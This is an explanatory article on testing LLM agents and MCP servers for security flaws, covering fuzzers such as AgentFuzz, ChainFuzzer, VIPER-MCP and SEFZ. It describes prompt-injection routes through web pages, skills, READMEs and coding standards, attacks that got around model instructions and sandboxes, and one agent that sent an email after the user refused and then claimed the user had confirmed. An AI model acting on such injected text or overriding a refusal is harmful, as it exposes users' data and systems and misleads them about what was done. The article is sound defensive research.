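To check whether a hostile web page could get OpsAgent to email a stranger, a tester can set up such a page, run the program and watch for an outgoing email. The run shows what a static report leaves open, such as whether the model calls the email tool at all and whether a guard stops the text before it reaches the tool.

Code analysis can find many more suspicious paths than turn out to work as attacks. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* describes TrustProbe, which found 1,566 paths in 11 agents from an installed skill to a dangerous operation. The team then ran the agents with test skills. The agents reached the operation on 1,150 of the paths (73%), but text from the skill reached the operation's arguments on only 104 of the 1,566 (7%). In all 104 cases, the text had a visible harmful effect, such as disclosing a file.

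### Why an agent is harder to fuzz than a file parser

A fuzzer for an image parser takes a valid image, changes some bytes and runs the parser, often thousands of times a second. Most of the altered files are nonsense, but the parser still processes them, and some make it crash. Random changes to an agent's input mostly produce spelling mistakes, but to reach a calculator tool, for example, the input has to be a sentence that the model treats as a request for arithmetic.

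Each attempt is also slow, because the agent waits for its model, often several times. When the TrustProbe team ran AgentFuzz, an earlier fuzzer for agents, about 2,425 attempts took 57 hours, or roughly 85 seconds each. At that speed, a fuzzer cannot rely on chance and has to use information from each failure to guide later attempts.

The same request can also produce different behaviour each time. Developers can turn down a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its replies are, but *Chronicle* (2026) notes that replies are not exactly reproducible even at zero. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran 19 tasks ten times on each of six models at a temperature of 1. On a scale where 1 means identical, the order of tool calls scored 0.87 and the arguments 0.69. Varying arguments did not make the agents noticeably worse at their tasks. This variation matters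 more in fuzzing, because a single missing quotation mark can determine whether a test triggers a flaw.

Finally, because crashes are a poor signal here, fuzzers for agents put a harmless marker in the test text and monitor the dangerous functions while the agent runs. A marker in one of those functions' arguments shows that outside text got through. (Fuzzers can look for other failures too, and *No Attack Required* (2026) tests skills against their own specifications.)

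### AgentFuzz: from function names to requests

Liu, Zhang and colleagues presented AgentFuzz in 2025 as the first fuzzer for this kind of flaw in agents. It works in four steps:

1. CodeQL finds every call to a function on a list of dangerous functions, then traces the chain of callers backwards as far as it can.
2. A language model reads the function and class names in the chain, infers what the tool is for and writes a request that should make the agent use it. For a chain from `calculate` to `eval`, it would write an arithmetic question.
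3. AgentFuzz sends the request to the agent, records which functions run and gives the request a score.
4. It rewrites the most promising request and tries again, until the marker reaches the dangerous call or five minutes have passed.

AgentFuzz can work with an incomplete chain because the agent itself makes the connection to the tool when it runs. AgentFuzz therefore needs only rough information about what the tool does. LLMSmith had to connect the agent to `calculate` through code, which is difficult when the framework looks the tool up in a table.

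The score for a request is

F = 0.5S + 0.5D − P

S is a score from 0 to 10 that a language model gives for how closely the functions that ran match the purpose of the target. D is 1/x, where x is the number of steps in the code between the nearest function reached and the dangerous call. P is a penalty that grows each time AgentFuzz picks the same request or chain, so that it tries others.

A request that scores 8 for meaning and stops four steps from its target gets a total of 4 + 0.125, or about 4.1, before any penalty. One that scores 3 for meaning but stops only two steps away gets 1.5 + 0.25, or about 1.8, so AgentFuzz works on the first. Distance, the main guide in conventional directed fuzzing, barely affects the result. The team's tests with parts switched off also suggest that distance helps little. The full system found 34 flaws, while a version guided only by distance found 27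 and one that picked requests at random found 26.

AgentFuzz has two ways to rewrite a request. If the agent used the wrong tool, a language model changes the wording. If the agent used the right tool but a condition in the code blocked the way, AgentFuzz works out what the condition requires. Take a calculator that accepts only text with a certain prefix:

```python
def calculate(text):
    if text.startswith("calc:"):
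        return eval(text[5:])
```

AgentFuzz detects that execution stopped at the `if`. It uses a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying logical conditions, to find a value of `text` that would pass the check. It then replaces the part of the request that matches the old value of `text` with the new value. This assumes that the model copies data from the request into the tool's arguments, which models often do.

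Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested AgentFuzz on 20 open-source applications, each with a web service and more than 1,000 GitHub stars. The applications contained 828 dangerous calls, and AgentFuzz confirmed 34 flaws in 14 of the applications. LLMSmith, the only baseline, found ten of the same flaws. The researchers then replaced the harmless markers with real attacks, and all 34 worked, although 14 required getting around the model's instructions and five required escaping a sandbox. The flaws had received 23 CVE numbers by publication, though one passage in the paper gives 27.

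The whole test took 69 hours of processor time, or almost exactly five minutes for each of the 828 calls. A longer list of dangerous functions would therefore increase that time roughly in proportion. Model fees were at most $6.90 per application.

### ChainFuzzer: flaws that need several tools

AgentFuzz looks for flaws that a single request can trigger, usually in one tool. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) looks for flaws that can arise when one tool's output feeds another. In its example, a user asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a result, saves it as a file and runs it, so it executes untrusted code even though each tool works as intended.

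ChainFuzzer first looks for tools whose inputs can influence a dangerous call. It then works backwards to find tools that could supply those inputs. It links two tools if one returns a value that the other accepts, such as a web address, or if one saves content that the other later reads. These rules produce many chains that no realistic task would need, so a language model filters them out. In a manual check of 200 of the remaining chains, 183 (91.5%) were correct at every link.

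The next problem is getting the agent to follow a chain. ChainFuzzer writes a step-by-step request, runs it and compares the agent's tool calls with the intended sequence. If the agent ran a file before creating it, for example, ChainFuzzer adds an instruction to create the file first. It accepts a request once the agent has followed the whole chain five times in a row.

ChainFuzzer inserts an attack only after that, either in the user's request or in outside content such as a web page. If the model refuses or alters the attack text, ChainFuzzer varies the text's form and leaves the rest of the request unchanged.

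Wu and colleagues report large gains from the last two stages, but each figure has a different denominator:

| Measure | Trials | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent follows the chain | 200 chains, 10 runs each | 541 of 2,000 (27.05%) | 1,909 of 2,000 (95.45%) |
| Five successes in a row | 200 chains | 19 of 200 (9.5%) | 185 of 200 (92.5%) |
| Attack takes effect | 100 confirmed flaws, 5 trials each | 91 of 500 (18.20%) | 443 of 500 (88.60%) |

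The first two rows measure how well the agent follows harmless requests. They show that the repaired requests make a variable agent fairly predictable, which helps with any kind of testing, but they don't measure how many flaws ChainFuzzer finds.

The third row compares five repeats of one attack text with five different variations. The sample contained only flaws that ChainFuzzer had already confirmed, so it excluded any flaw that the variations had failed to trigger. The 88.60% therefore shows how reliably ChainFuzzer can repeat its own successes, not its chance of triggering an undiscovered flaw. A better measure of the variations' contribution is the number of confirmed flaws, which was 365 for the full system and 132 without the variations.

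Those 365 flaws were in 19 of the 20 open-source agents and frameworks tested, and 302 of them needed more than one tool. The 20 applications had 998 tools in total and ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The test took 68 hours and used 120.8 million tokens (the units of text that models process), or about 330,000 per flaw. Wu and colleagues compared ChainFuzzer only with reduced versions of itself.

AgentFuzz found less than a tenth as many flaws as ChainFuzzer, in a test set that shared 13 projects with ChainFuzzer's. Part of the difference comes from what counts as a flaw. ChainFuzzer counts a command-injection flaw as soon as the attacker's text reaches a command function, and Wu and colleagues do not say that they excluded tools meant to run commands. Maintainers might call some of these results expected behaviour. The paper gives no CVE numbers or developer confirmations that would help settle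 the question.

The 365 flaws also end in at most 199 tools, because ChainFuzzer found a dangerous call that inputs could influence in only that many. Some tools must therefore be the endpoint of more than one flaw, and one good guard at a tool's dangerous call could fix all the flaws that end there. Wu and colleagues recommend putting guards at these calls and at the boundaries between tools.

### VIPER-MCP: testing the servers that supply tools

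VIPER-MCP applies a similar method to MCP servers, starting with the CodeQL queries described earlier. Each alert gives a file and a line, but the fuzzer must request a specific tool, and a server may offer a dozen similar ones. A second set of queries therefore finds the function containing the suspicious line and matches it to a tool.

A language model then writes a request in four different styles, and a test agent connected to the server carries out each version. Each attempt is scored separately on whether the agent called the right tool and how far the test value travelled inside it. VIPER-MCP rewrites the wording around the value if the agent chose the wrong tool, and changes only the value if the tool was right but the value did not get through. In a test, using a single rewriting method for both problems reduced the number of vulnerable servers detected from 120 to 86.

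The value often fails to get through because the model alters it. One server, context-sync, placed a file path inside an operating-system command without checking it. The test agent called the right tool in the first round, but its model kept correcting the odd-looking path as if it were a typo. The path first arrived unchanged in about the seventh round. The model's corrections happened to protect the server until then, but the server's developer had not written this protection and could not rely on it.

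*VIPER-MCP* reports that its system confirmed 106 flaws in a scan of public servers, and that these flaws have received 67 CVE numbers so far. It excluded tools designed to run commands and required each finding to produce a visible effect, both stricter conditions than ChainFuzzer's.

The team also compared VIPER-MCP with two existing scanners on 130 vulnerable servers and 130 that two experts had judged safe:

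| Scanner | Vulnerable servers detected | Safe servers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | 120 of 130 | 0 of 130 |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 47 of 130 | 56 of 130 |
| Cisco's MCP Scanner | 35 of 130 | 32 of 130 |

MCPSafetyScanner probes a running server without guidance from its code, and Cisco's scanner relies mainly on the tools' descriptions. The comparison favours VIPER-MCP because it had itself discovered 67 of the vulnerable servers. According to the paper, the ten misses involved types of flaw that VIPER-MCP does not look for, so they must all be among the other 63 servers. It detected 53 of those 63, or 84%, which is still far ahead of the other scanners' overall results.

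On a random sample of 500 servers, the process took about 15 minutes per server, of which static analysis took less than 90 seconds. At that rate, one machine would need about 14 months to test all 39,884 repositories.

### Static analysis still chooses the targets

All three systems run the agent only against targets that static analysis picked out. This saves much time, but they never test any flaw the static analysis misses.

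The most obvious limit is the list of dangerous functions each tool checks. ChainFuzzer's list covers code, commands, databases, web requests and templates, but not reading or writing files. VIPER-MCP covers commands, web requests and files, but not databases or code injection, so it would not check for the flaw in the three-line calculator if someone offered it as an MCP server. The lists also depend on which functions researchers believe are safe. Liu, Zhang and colleagues recommend numexpr's `evaluate` as a safer replacement for `eval`, although attackers could once run code through `evaluate` in LangChain.

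VIPER-MCP's queries drop a path if they detect a guard on it, so a faulty guard like the one in LoLLMs could keep a real flaw from being tested. ChainFuzzer's plausibility filter could also exclude a real flaw, because an attacker may ask for a sequence of tools that no ordinary task would need.

### What a failed attempt proves

A test can fail to trigger a flaw even when the code is unsafe, as Reiner's first attempts on the LoLLMs calculator showed. The model may have chosen another tool or altered the value, or the flaw may need two requests.

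Liu, Zhang and colleagues checked 83 calls that AgentFuzz had not flagged and found that one was vulnerable, which gives a rough idea of how often the calls it doesn't flag are vulnerable. The call was in the coding agent Devika, which stored text from one request and used it dangerously in the next.

AgentFuzz left almost 800 calls unflagged, and a sample of 83 of them contained one missed flaw. The same rate across all of them would mean about ten missed flaws, alongside the 34 it found. Because the sample is small, the true number of missed flaws could be anywhere from one to about 50, which would put AgentFuzz's recall between 40% and 97%. The paper reports 97%, measured against a list of 35 flaws, 34 of which AgentFuzz had found.

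A clean test result can be weak evidence that an agent is safe. Lv and colleagues found that AgentFuzz generated 30 requests from the 171 call chains its static stage had identified in Aider. None of the requests reached a dangerous call, so the test gave almost no evidence about whether those calls were safe. Their own tool, AgentLens, confirmed eight flaws in Aider using conversations of up to five turns, but it missed five of 20 known flaws in OpenClaw.

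The TrustProbe team's 57-hour run of AgentFuzz found nothing in four agents where TrustProbe had confirmed 20 flaws. TrustProbe put its text in an installed skill, which agents may treat as instructions to follow, while AgentFuzz put its text in a user's request. When the team pasted the text of TrustProbe's successful skills into ordinary requests, only seven of the 20 attacks still worked. The difference in delivery could explain why AgentFuzz missed the other 13 flaws, but not why it missed the seven that a request could trigger.

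Repeating a test can help confirm a flaw, but it may take many attempts. In ChainFuzzer's experiment, an unvaried attack on a known flaw worked 18.2% of the time. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, the probability of five failures in a row would be 0.818⁵, or about 37%. It would take 15 attempts to bring that below 5%. But a model may refuse the same text every time, in which case repeating the test would never reveal the flaw.

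A failed attempt is more informative if the tester knows where it stopped. If a guard rejected the marker, the attempt is evidence about the guard, at least for that input. If the agent never called the tool, the tester has learned only how the model responded to one request.

### Replacing the model

A developer can switch an agent to a different model without changing the rest of the code, and the new model may respond differently to the same tests. VIPER-MCP measured this effect by trying five models in two roles: writing and scoring the tests, and running the test agent. It tested all 25 combinations on the 130 vulnerable servers.

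| Model that wrote and scored the tests | Servers on which it triggered a flaw, depending on the agent's model |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83 to 88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 to 80 |
| GLM-4-32B | 71 to 75 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20 to 29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 to 2 |

Changing the model that wrote the tests could change the total by more than 80 servers, while changing the agent's model never changed it by more than ten. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest score, near zero, because it refused to write the tests, so its score is not evidence of whether the servers are secure. A clean report from such a tool is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model wrote the tests.

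Changing the agent's model had little effect, which suggests that these flaws are in the servers' code and that switching models would not have protected their users. But the table gives only totals, which could be similar even if different servers failed with each model. It also covers only five models, and a more cautious one might refuse more of the requests. AgentLens gave similarly steady totals in Aider, with seven or eight flaws in each of five runs using Claude Opus 4.6 and seven using GLM-5.2.

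A model change can also make an unrepaired program look repaired. Suppose a tester saves a request that triggers a flaw, and the developer then installs a model that refuses the request. The saved request no longer triggers the flaw, but the dangerous code is still there. A differently worded request or another model change could trigger it again.

Testers can avoid this by leaving the model out. The scanner in *Exposed by Design* (2026) sends test values straight to an MCP server's tools. This shows how the server handles a bad argument, but not whether anyone could get a model to supply it.

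Once a test has succeeded, a developer can also save the model's reply along with the request. *Chronicle* describes a system that replays recorded replies while running new versions of chosen parts of the program. On six recorded failures, its tests flagged every version without the guard and accepted the repaired ones. The replay checks whether a new guard stops the argument that caused the original failure, whichever model the agent uses next, but it cannot show whether the guard would stop a different argument.

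## Flaws that leave no recognisable pattern in the code

The fuzzers for agents rely on a list of functions that outside text should never reach. `exec` clearly belongs on the list, but a tool that sends email is hard to classify because the owner wants the agent to send most of its messages. To identify the unwanted ones, a tester needs to know what the owner intended, which the code may not record.

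### One function, two intentions

Suppose a company's assistant stores its conversations, and this function returns one of them:

```python
def read_conversation(user, conversation_id):
    conversation = database.find(conversation_id)
    if conversation.company == user.company:
        return conversation.messages
```

A function that lets any employee read any of an assistant's conversations is correct if the assistant handles a shared customer-service inbox, but it is a vulnerability if employees use the assistant privately.

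A program has a policy flaw if it allows something its owner does not mean to allow, even though every operation in the code works as written. The shared inbox and the private assistant run the same code, but their owners mean to allow different things. An analyser that reads only the code has to give the same answer for both, so it is wrong about one of them, however sophisticated it is.

Scanners avoid this problem with ordinary flaws because nearly all owners agree about them. Hardly anyone wants strangers to run code on their server, so whoever writes a rule for `exec` can assume that every owner forbids this. The argument also rules out only certainty. An analyser may still guess P correctly, because documentation, past fixes and the behaviour of similar functions often give clues to it.

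### Forbidden lists and ownership checks

Zhang and colleagues ran into this limit when they tested ClawAudit, their set of custom rules, on OpenClaw's past advisories. In sixteen of the advisories, a list of forbidden items lacked an entry. With these rules, Semgrep flagged six (37.5%) and CodeQL eight (50%), much smaller shares than for symbolic links. Some of these hits may be luck, as with ClawAudit's other scores.

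Code that mishandles symbolic links lacks a particular check, and a rule can look for its absence. A forbidden list with a missing entry looks like any other list. Suppose an agent may not open the folders `.ssh` and `.aws`, where programs often keep keys. Whether `.config` belongs on the list too depends on what this user keeps there. (Some lists are wrong by any standard. Anyone who knows Python well could have seen that PALChain's list left out a way to load modules.)

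Code analysis rules can detect some missing ownership checks but not others. Ten of the advisories involved a request that names a resource, such as a conversation, which may belong to someone else. In some, OpenClaw had a named function for checking permission, and a rule could report code that did not call it. In others, according to Zhang and colleagues, the need for a check followed only from an unstated assumption about which session owned which resource.

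They suggest that a future analyser could collect the ownership checks a program makes in most places and report the places that lack them. This would catch a missing check that the developers usually include, but not one they forgot everywhere.

### What agents add to an old problem

All software can have policy flaws. Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, drew 50 recent flaws at random from 45 software projects of many kinds. They judged that 21 (42%) fitted no general pattern that a conventional analyser could search for. These flaws depended, for example, on an application's own permission rules or on whether a particular check was good enough.

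Agents widen the gap between B(c) and P. A conventional shop program sends only the emails its developers coded, such as receipts, so it cannot send the customer list to a stranger unless someone programmed it to. An agent with an email tool can initially send anything to anyone, and its developer has to remove the abilities the owner does not want. The model then chooses among the remaining actions while the program runs, so B(c) also depends on the model and the text it reads.

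Agents are often permitted to take powerful actions. A local agent such as OpenClaw runs with all the privileges of the person who starts it, and Zhang and colleagues point out that it has no internal boundary to contain a fault in one component.

Text can misdirect actions that an agent is permitted to take. Lv and colleagues found that a hostile coding standard, supplied as project guidance, could lead the coding assistant Aider to write unsafe database code (CVE-2026-10176). In doing so, Aider was following project guidance and writing code, as it is meant to. The CVE record classes the flaw as SQL injection, but the unsafe query is in the program that Aider writes, so a scan of Aider's own source code would not find it.

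In the other case, CVE-2026-10177, a project's README presented an internal cloud address as the location of its documentation. During an ordinary programming task, Aider's web tool requested that address. Aider asks its user to approve such requests, but neither the approval step nor the tool checks where the address leads.

The evidence for this second case is limited. Lv and colleagues demonstrated the request but not a theft of data, and their test messages also asked Aider to fetch the address, so the README was not the only cause. A conventional rule could also detect the missing check for internal addresses, but adding that check would not stop instructions in a README from sending Aider to an attacker's public website.

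### Loops with no effective limit

Some policies are so widely shared that an analyser can assume them, even when they concern behaviour specific to agents. For example, no owner wants an agent to keep calling a paid model forever. The following loop could do that:

```python
reply = model(messages)
while reply.tool_call:
    messages.append(run_tool(reply.tool_call))
    reply = model(messages)
```

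The loop has an exit, which it reaches when the model returns no tool call, but an outsider's text can influence whether that happens. Each round costs money and lengthens the conversation that the program sends in the next round.

In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this failure an infinite agentic loop, which they define as a feedback path that can repeatedly trigger costly actions, or keep adding to stored data, without an effective limit. They found a loop like the one above in the code that connects the bisheng project to a model provider.

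A rule that flagged every loop would be useless, because every agent needs one. The team's static analyser, IAL-Scan, therefore looks for loops that no limit covers:

1. It translates Python programs written with any of eight agent frameworks into a common set of facts about model calls, tools, loops, stored messages and limits.
2. It builds a graph of which steps can lead to which others. Like AgentFlow's graph, it includes links that only the framework creates.
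3. It finds groups of steps that can all lead back to one another. It keeps a group if an agent can reach it and if it contains a costly action or adds to stored data.
4. It works out what decides whether the cycle continues, and whether a limit covers the whole cycle. A ten-turn cap on an inner agent, for example, does not stop an outer loop from starting that agent again.
5. A language model, GPT-5.5, reads the relevant code and removes candidates that appear harmless.

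In 6,549 agent projects, the first four steps produced 340 candidates, which the language model reduced to 74. Hou and colleagues confirmed 68 of these, in 47 projects, for a precision of 92%. Without the language model step, precision would have been 20%. The most common patterns were retries after an error (17 cases), repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between agents (14). In all six false alarms the loop was real, but a limit set elsewhere, such as a framework's default of three rounds, would have stopped it.

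Two researchers confirmed each loop by reading the code and agreeing that no strong limit covered it. They did not run the agents to see how long the loops would last. The language model's filtering also varied between runs, and two repeat runs kept 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed loops.

The team checked alerts from two other methods and found seven loops that IAL-Scan had missed. But it ran those methods only on the 264 projects in which IAL-Scan had found a candidate, so the number of loops IAL-Scan missed in the other 6,285 projects is unknown.

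IAL-Scan works because it checks for a very general policy, that an agent has a limit on how many rounds it runs. It can't check whether that limit should be ten or two hundred, because that depends on the agent's job and only the owner can decide it.

### A skill's own rules as the specification

Many agent skills include safety rules that the developer wrote in plain English, such as a requirement to ask the user before deleting a document. *No Attack Required* describes a fuzzer, SEFZ, that uses these rules as the specification and tests whether the agent follows them.

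For the rule "Deletes require user confirmation", a language model first picks out the restricted action and the step that must come before it. A fixed procedure then turns these into a forbidden path. In the paper's notation, the general form of such a path is

φ = ({tainted}, {exec}, {ask})

Here "tainted" marks an event that handles outside data, "exec" an action that changes something, and "ask" a request for confirmation. A run breaks the rule if a chain of events leads from a tainted event to an exec event with no ask event in between. SEFZ looks for this familiar pattern of source, sink and guard in a record of what the agent did, not in the program's code.

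SEFZ then generates requests that an ordinary user might make, with no hostile instructions, and runs them in a sandbox that simulates real-world effects. It varies the wording of the requests. For example, a request might say "take care of" a file instead of "delete" it, or claim that the user's wife has already agreed. A run scores one third if outside data appears, two thirds if the restricted action also appears, and one if the two are connected without a confirmation. SEFZ uses these scores to choose its next variations.

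Of the 402 skills tested, 120 (30%) broke at least one of their own rules. The researchers picked them from 13,433 skills in OpenClaw's marketplace because they had explicit safety rules and could take risky actions, so the figure does not apply to skills in general. SEFZ also ran each request three times and combined the results, so the 30% is the share of tested skills that can break a rule, not how often they do.

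One smart-home skill required confirmation before unlocking a door. Its script waited for a typed answer, which the agent could not give, and then treated the failure to get one as consent. The skill also offered a general command that skipped the check, and the agent used that command when a user asked it to unlock the front door. A person reading the script could have found both mistakes. The marketplace temporarily hid the skill from the public.

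The second case is closer to a pure policy flaw. A skill for email and calendars required the agent to get the user's confirmation before sending a message. The agent asked, the user refused, and the agent sent the email anyway. The agent said the user had already confirmed by supplying the message's details. The skill's instructions never defined what counted as confirmation or what to do after a refusal.

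Reading the rules beforehand would not have reliably prevented these failures. Claude Opus 4.6 had rated every safety rule as well written in 46 of the 120 skills that failed. The paper does not give the same figure for the 282 skills that passed, so it is unclear whether low ratings predict failures.

SEFZ always checks a few universal rules, which cover credentials, deletion and running code remotely, but otherwise it depends on the rules written in the skill's text. It can do little when a rule is missing. For example, one skill for managing remote computers required confirmation before adding a computer but not before changing a file's permissions. The developer may have forgotten to require confirmation for permission changes or may not have wanted it.

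### Can a language model work out what the owner meant?

Human reviewers often guess a developer's intentions from a function's purpose. Liu and Böhme designed a prompt, CREED, that has a language model do the same for a single function. The model lists what the code does and what the developer must have assumed, then judges whether each assumption is reasonable and looks for conditions under which it would fail.

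One of their examples is a function that cancels a payment in PublicCMS, a program for managing websites. The function first checked that the payment was still pending and belonged to the right website. The model inferred the developer's assumption that any user of the same site had enough authority to cancel the payment. It flagged this as unreasonable because one user could cancel another's payment, which was the actual flaw (CVE-2026-2010).

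Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, CREED correctly explained 39 of the 50 flaws in the sample, including 15 of the 21 that fitted no general pattern. The same model explained 12 of those 21 with a simpler prompt and extended reasoning, so most of this ability seems to come from the model rather than CREED's method. Liu and Böhme also checked the first finding for each function and judged 13 of these 50 findings to be false alarms. In ten of the 13, another function already prevented the problem.

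The test was easier than a real review because every function in it was known to be vulnerable. CREED produced about six findings per function. At that rate, a project with 5,000 functions would generate about 31,000 findings, and a much larger share would probably be false, because most functions in a project have no flaw.

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) compared seven methods based on language models with four traditional tools. It found that the models could infer intentions that the traditional tools often missed, but the methods were still far from reliable enough for real projects.

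#### Evidence from agent software

Hou and colleagues tested whether a general-purpose model could replace IAL-Scan. They asked GPT-5.5 to find infinite agentic loops in the 264 projects with candidate loops. They ran the model through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and also tested it by giving it one file at a time.

| Method | Alerts | Confirmed loops found (of 68) | Average tokens per project |
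|---|---|---|---|
| IAL-Scan | 74 | 68 | 4,200 |
| Codex, examining the whole project | 140 | 50 | 141,900 |
| GPT-5.5, one file at a time | 183 | 23 | 18,100 |

The comparison favours IAL-Scan because the 68 loops are its own confirmed findings. Codex also had only three minutes per project, and it timed out or failed on 75 projects. It still found 50 of the 68 loops, which is a respectable result under those conditions. The file-by-file method read only about 37% of the Python files and truncated long ones.

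The false alarms are a more serious weakness. The two general methods flagged 239 places that IAL-Scan had not, and only seven of them contained a real failure. Many of the others were tutorials, loops that wait for a person to type, or workflows that already had a limit. The prompts described the kind of failure to look for, so the model made these mistakes because it misjudged how the programs worked, not because it had to guess the owner's policy.

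Lv and colleagues got better results with AgentLens, a system that combines a model's review with tests that run the agent. Claude Code first reads the agent's source code, using ten sets of instructions based on OWASP's list of risks for agents. AgentLens then works out possible attack paths from the suspected weaknesses and the guards it finds, and tries each one. In five coding agents, it tested 70 paths and confirmed 44 flaws, taking about 40 minutes per agent. Twelve of the flaws have CVE numbers so far.

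AgentLens found 15 of the 20 known OpenClaw flaws and raised no false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 working alone found none in one attempt and two in each of two others. This difference is weak evidence of how well the model can infer intent, because Lv and colleagues defined what would count as a violation before the audit began. They also chose flaws with clear consequences, such as remote code execution, which nearly every owner would want to prevent. AgentLens is good at finding a route to a failure that people have already specified.

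#### When a model finds what a scanner missed

A model can find flaws that scanners miss without inferring anyone's policy. Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (*Beyond Static Guarantees*, 2026) examined 654 Python samples in which neither Bandit nor Semgrep had found a problem. A language model suspected flaws in 235 of them, and tests that ran the code confirmed at least part of an attack in 95 (15% of the 654). The samples came from security datasets, so this rate does not apply to ordinary software.

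The tests often confirmed flaws such as predictable random numbers and weak protection of stored passwords. Better rules could describe many of these mistakes because they are visible in the code, as when a program calls a fast hashing function on a password. The scanners lacked rules for these cases, but they did not need to know what a particular owner wanted.

Some tools built around language models do not look for policy flaws. *Argus* (Liang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) defines a vulnerability as a path along which data can travel from a source to a sink. It uses several AI agents to find more sinks and repair breaks in the paths, but under its definition, the function that returns a colleague's conversation is a vulnerability only if someone has declared that reading a conversation is dangerous.

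#### Rules that nobody recorded

One flaw that CREED missed shows why better reasoning may not be enough. A function in a file-sharing application let users share a file if they had permission to share (CVE-2026-32761), but the application's policy was that people who could not download a file should not be able to share it. That rule is sensible, but another application might reasonably let an assistant pass on confidential files without opening them.

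A reviewer that read the whole project might have found the rule elsewhere, but only if the developers had recorded it. A newer, more capable model would also need that record. Liu and Böhme conclude that further progress requires giving the reviewer the application's security policy and a description of whom the application trusts. Given the sharing rule, even a simple scanner could check whether the function tests for permission to download.
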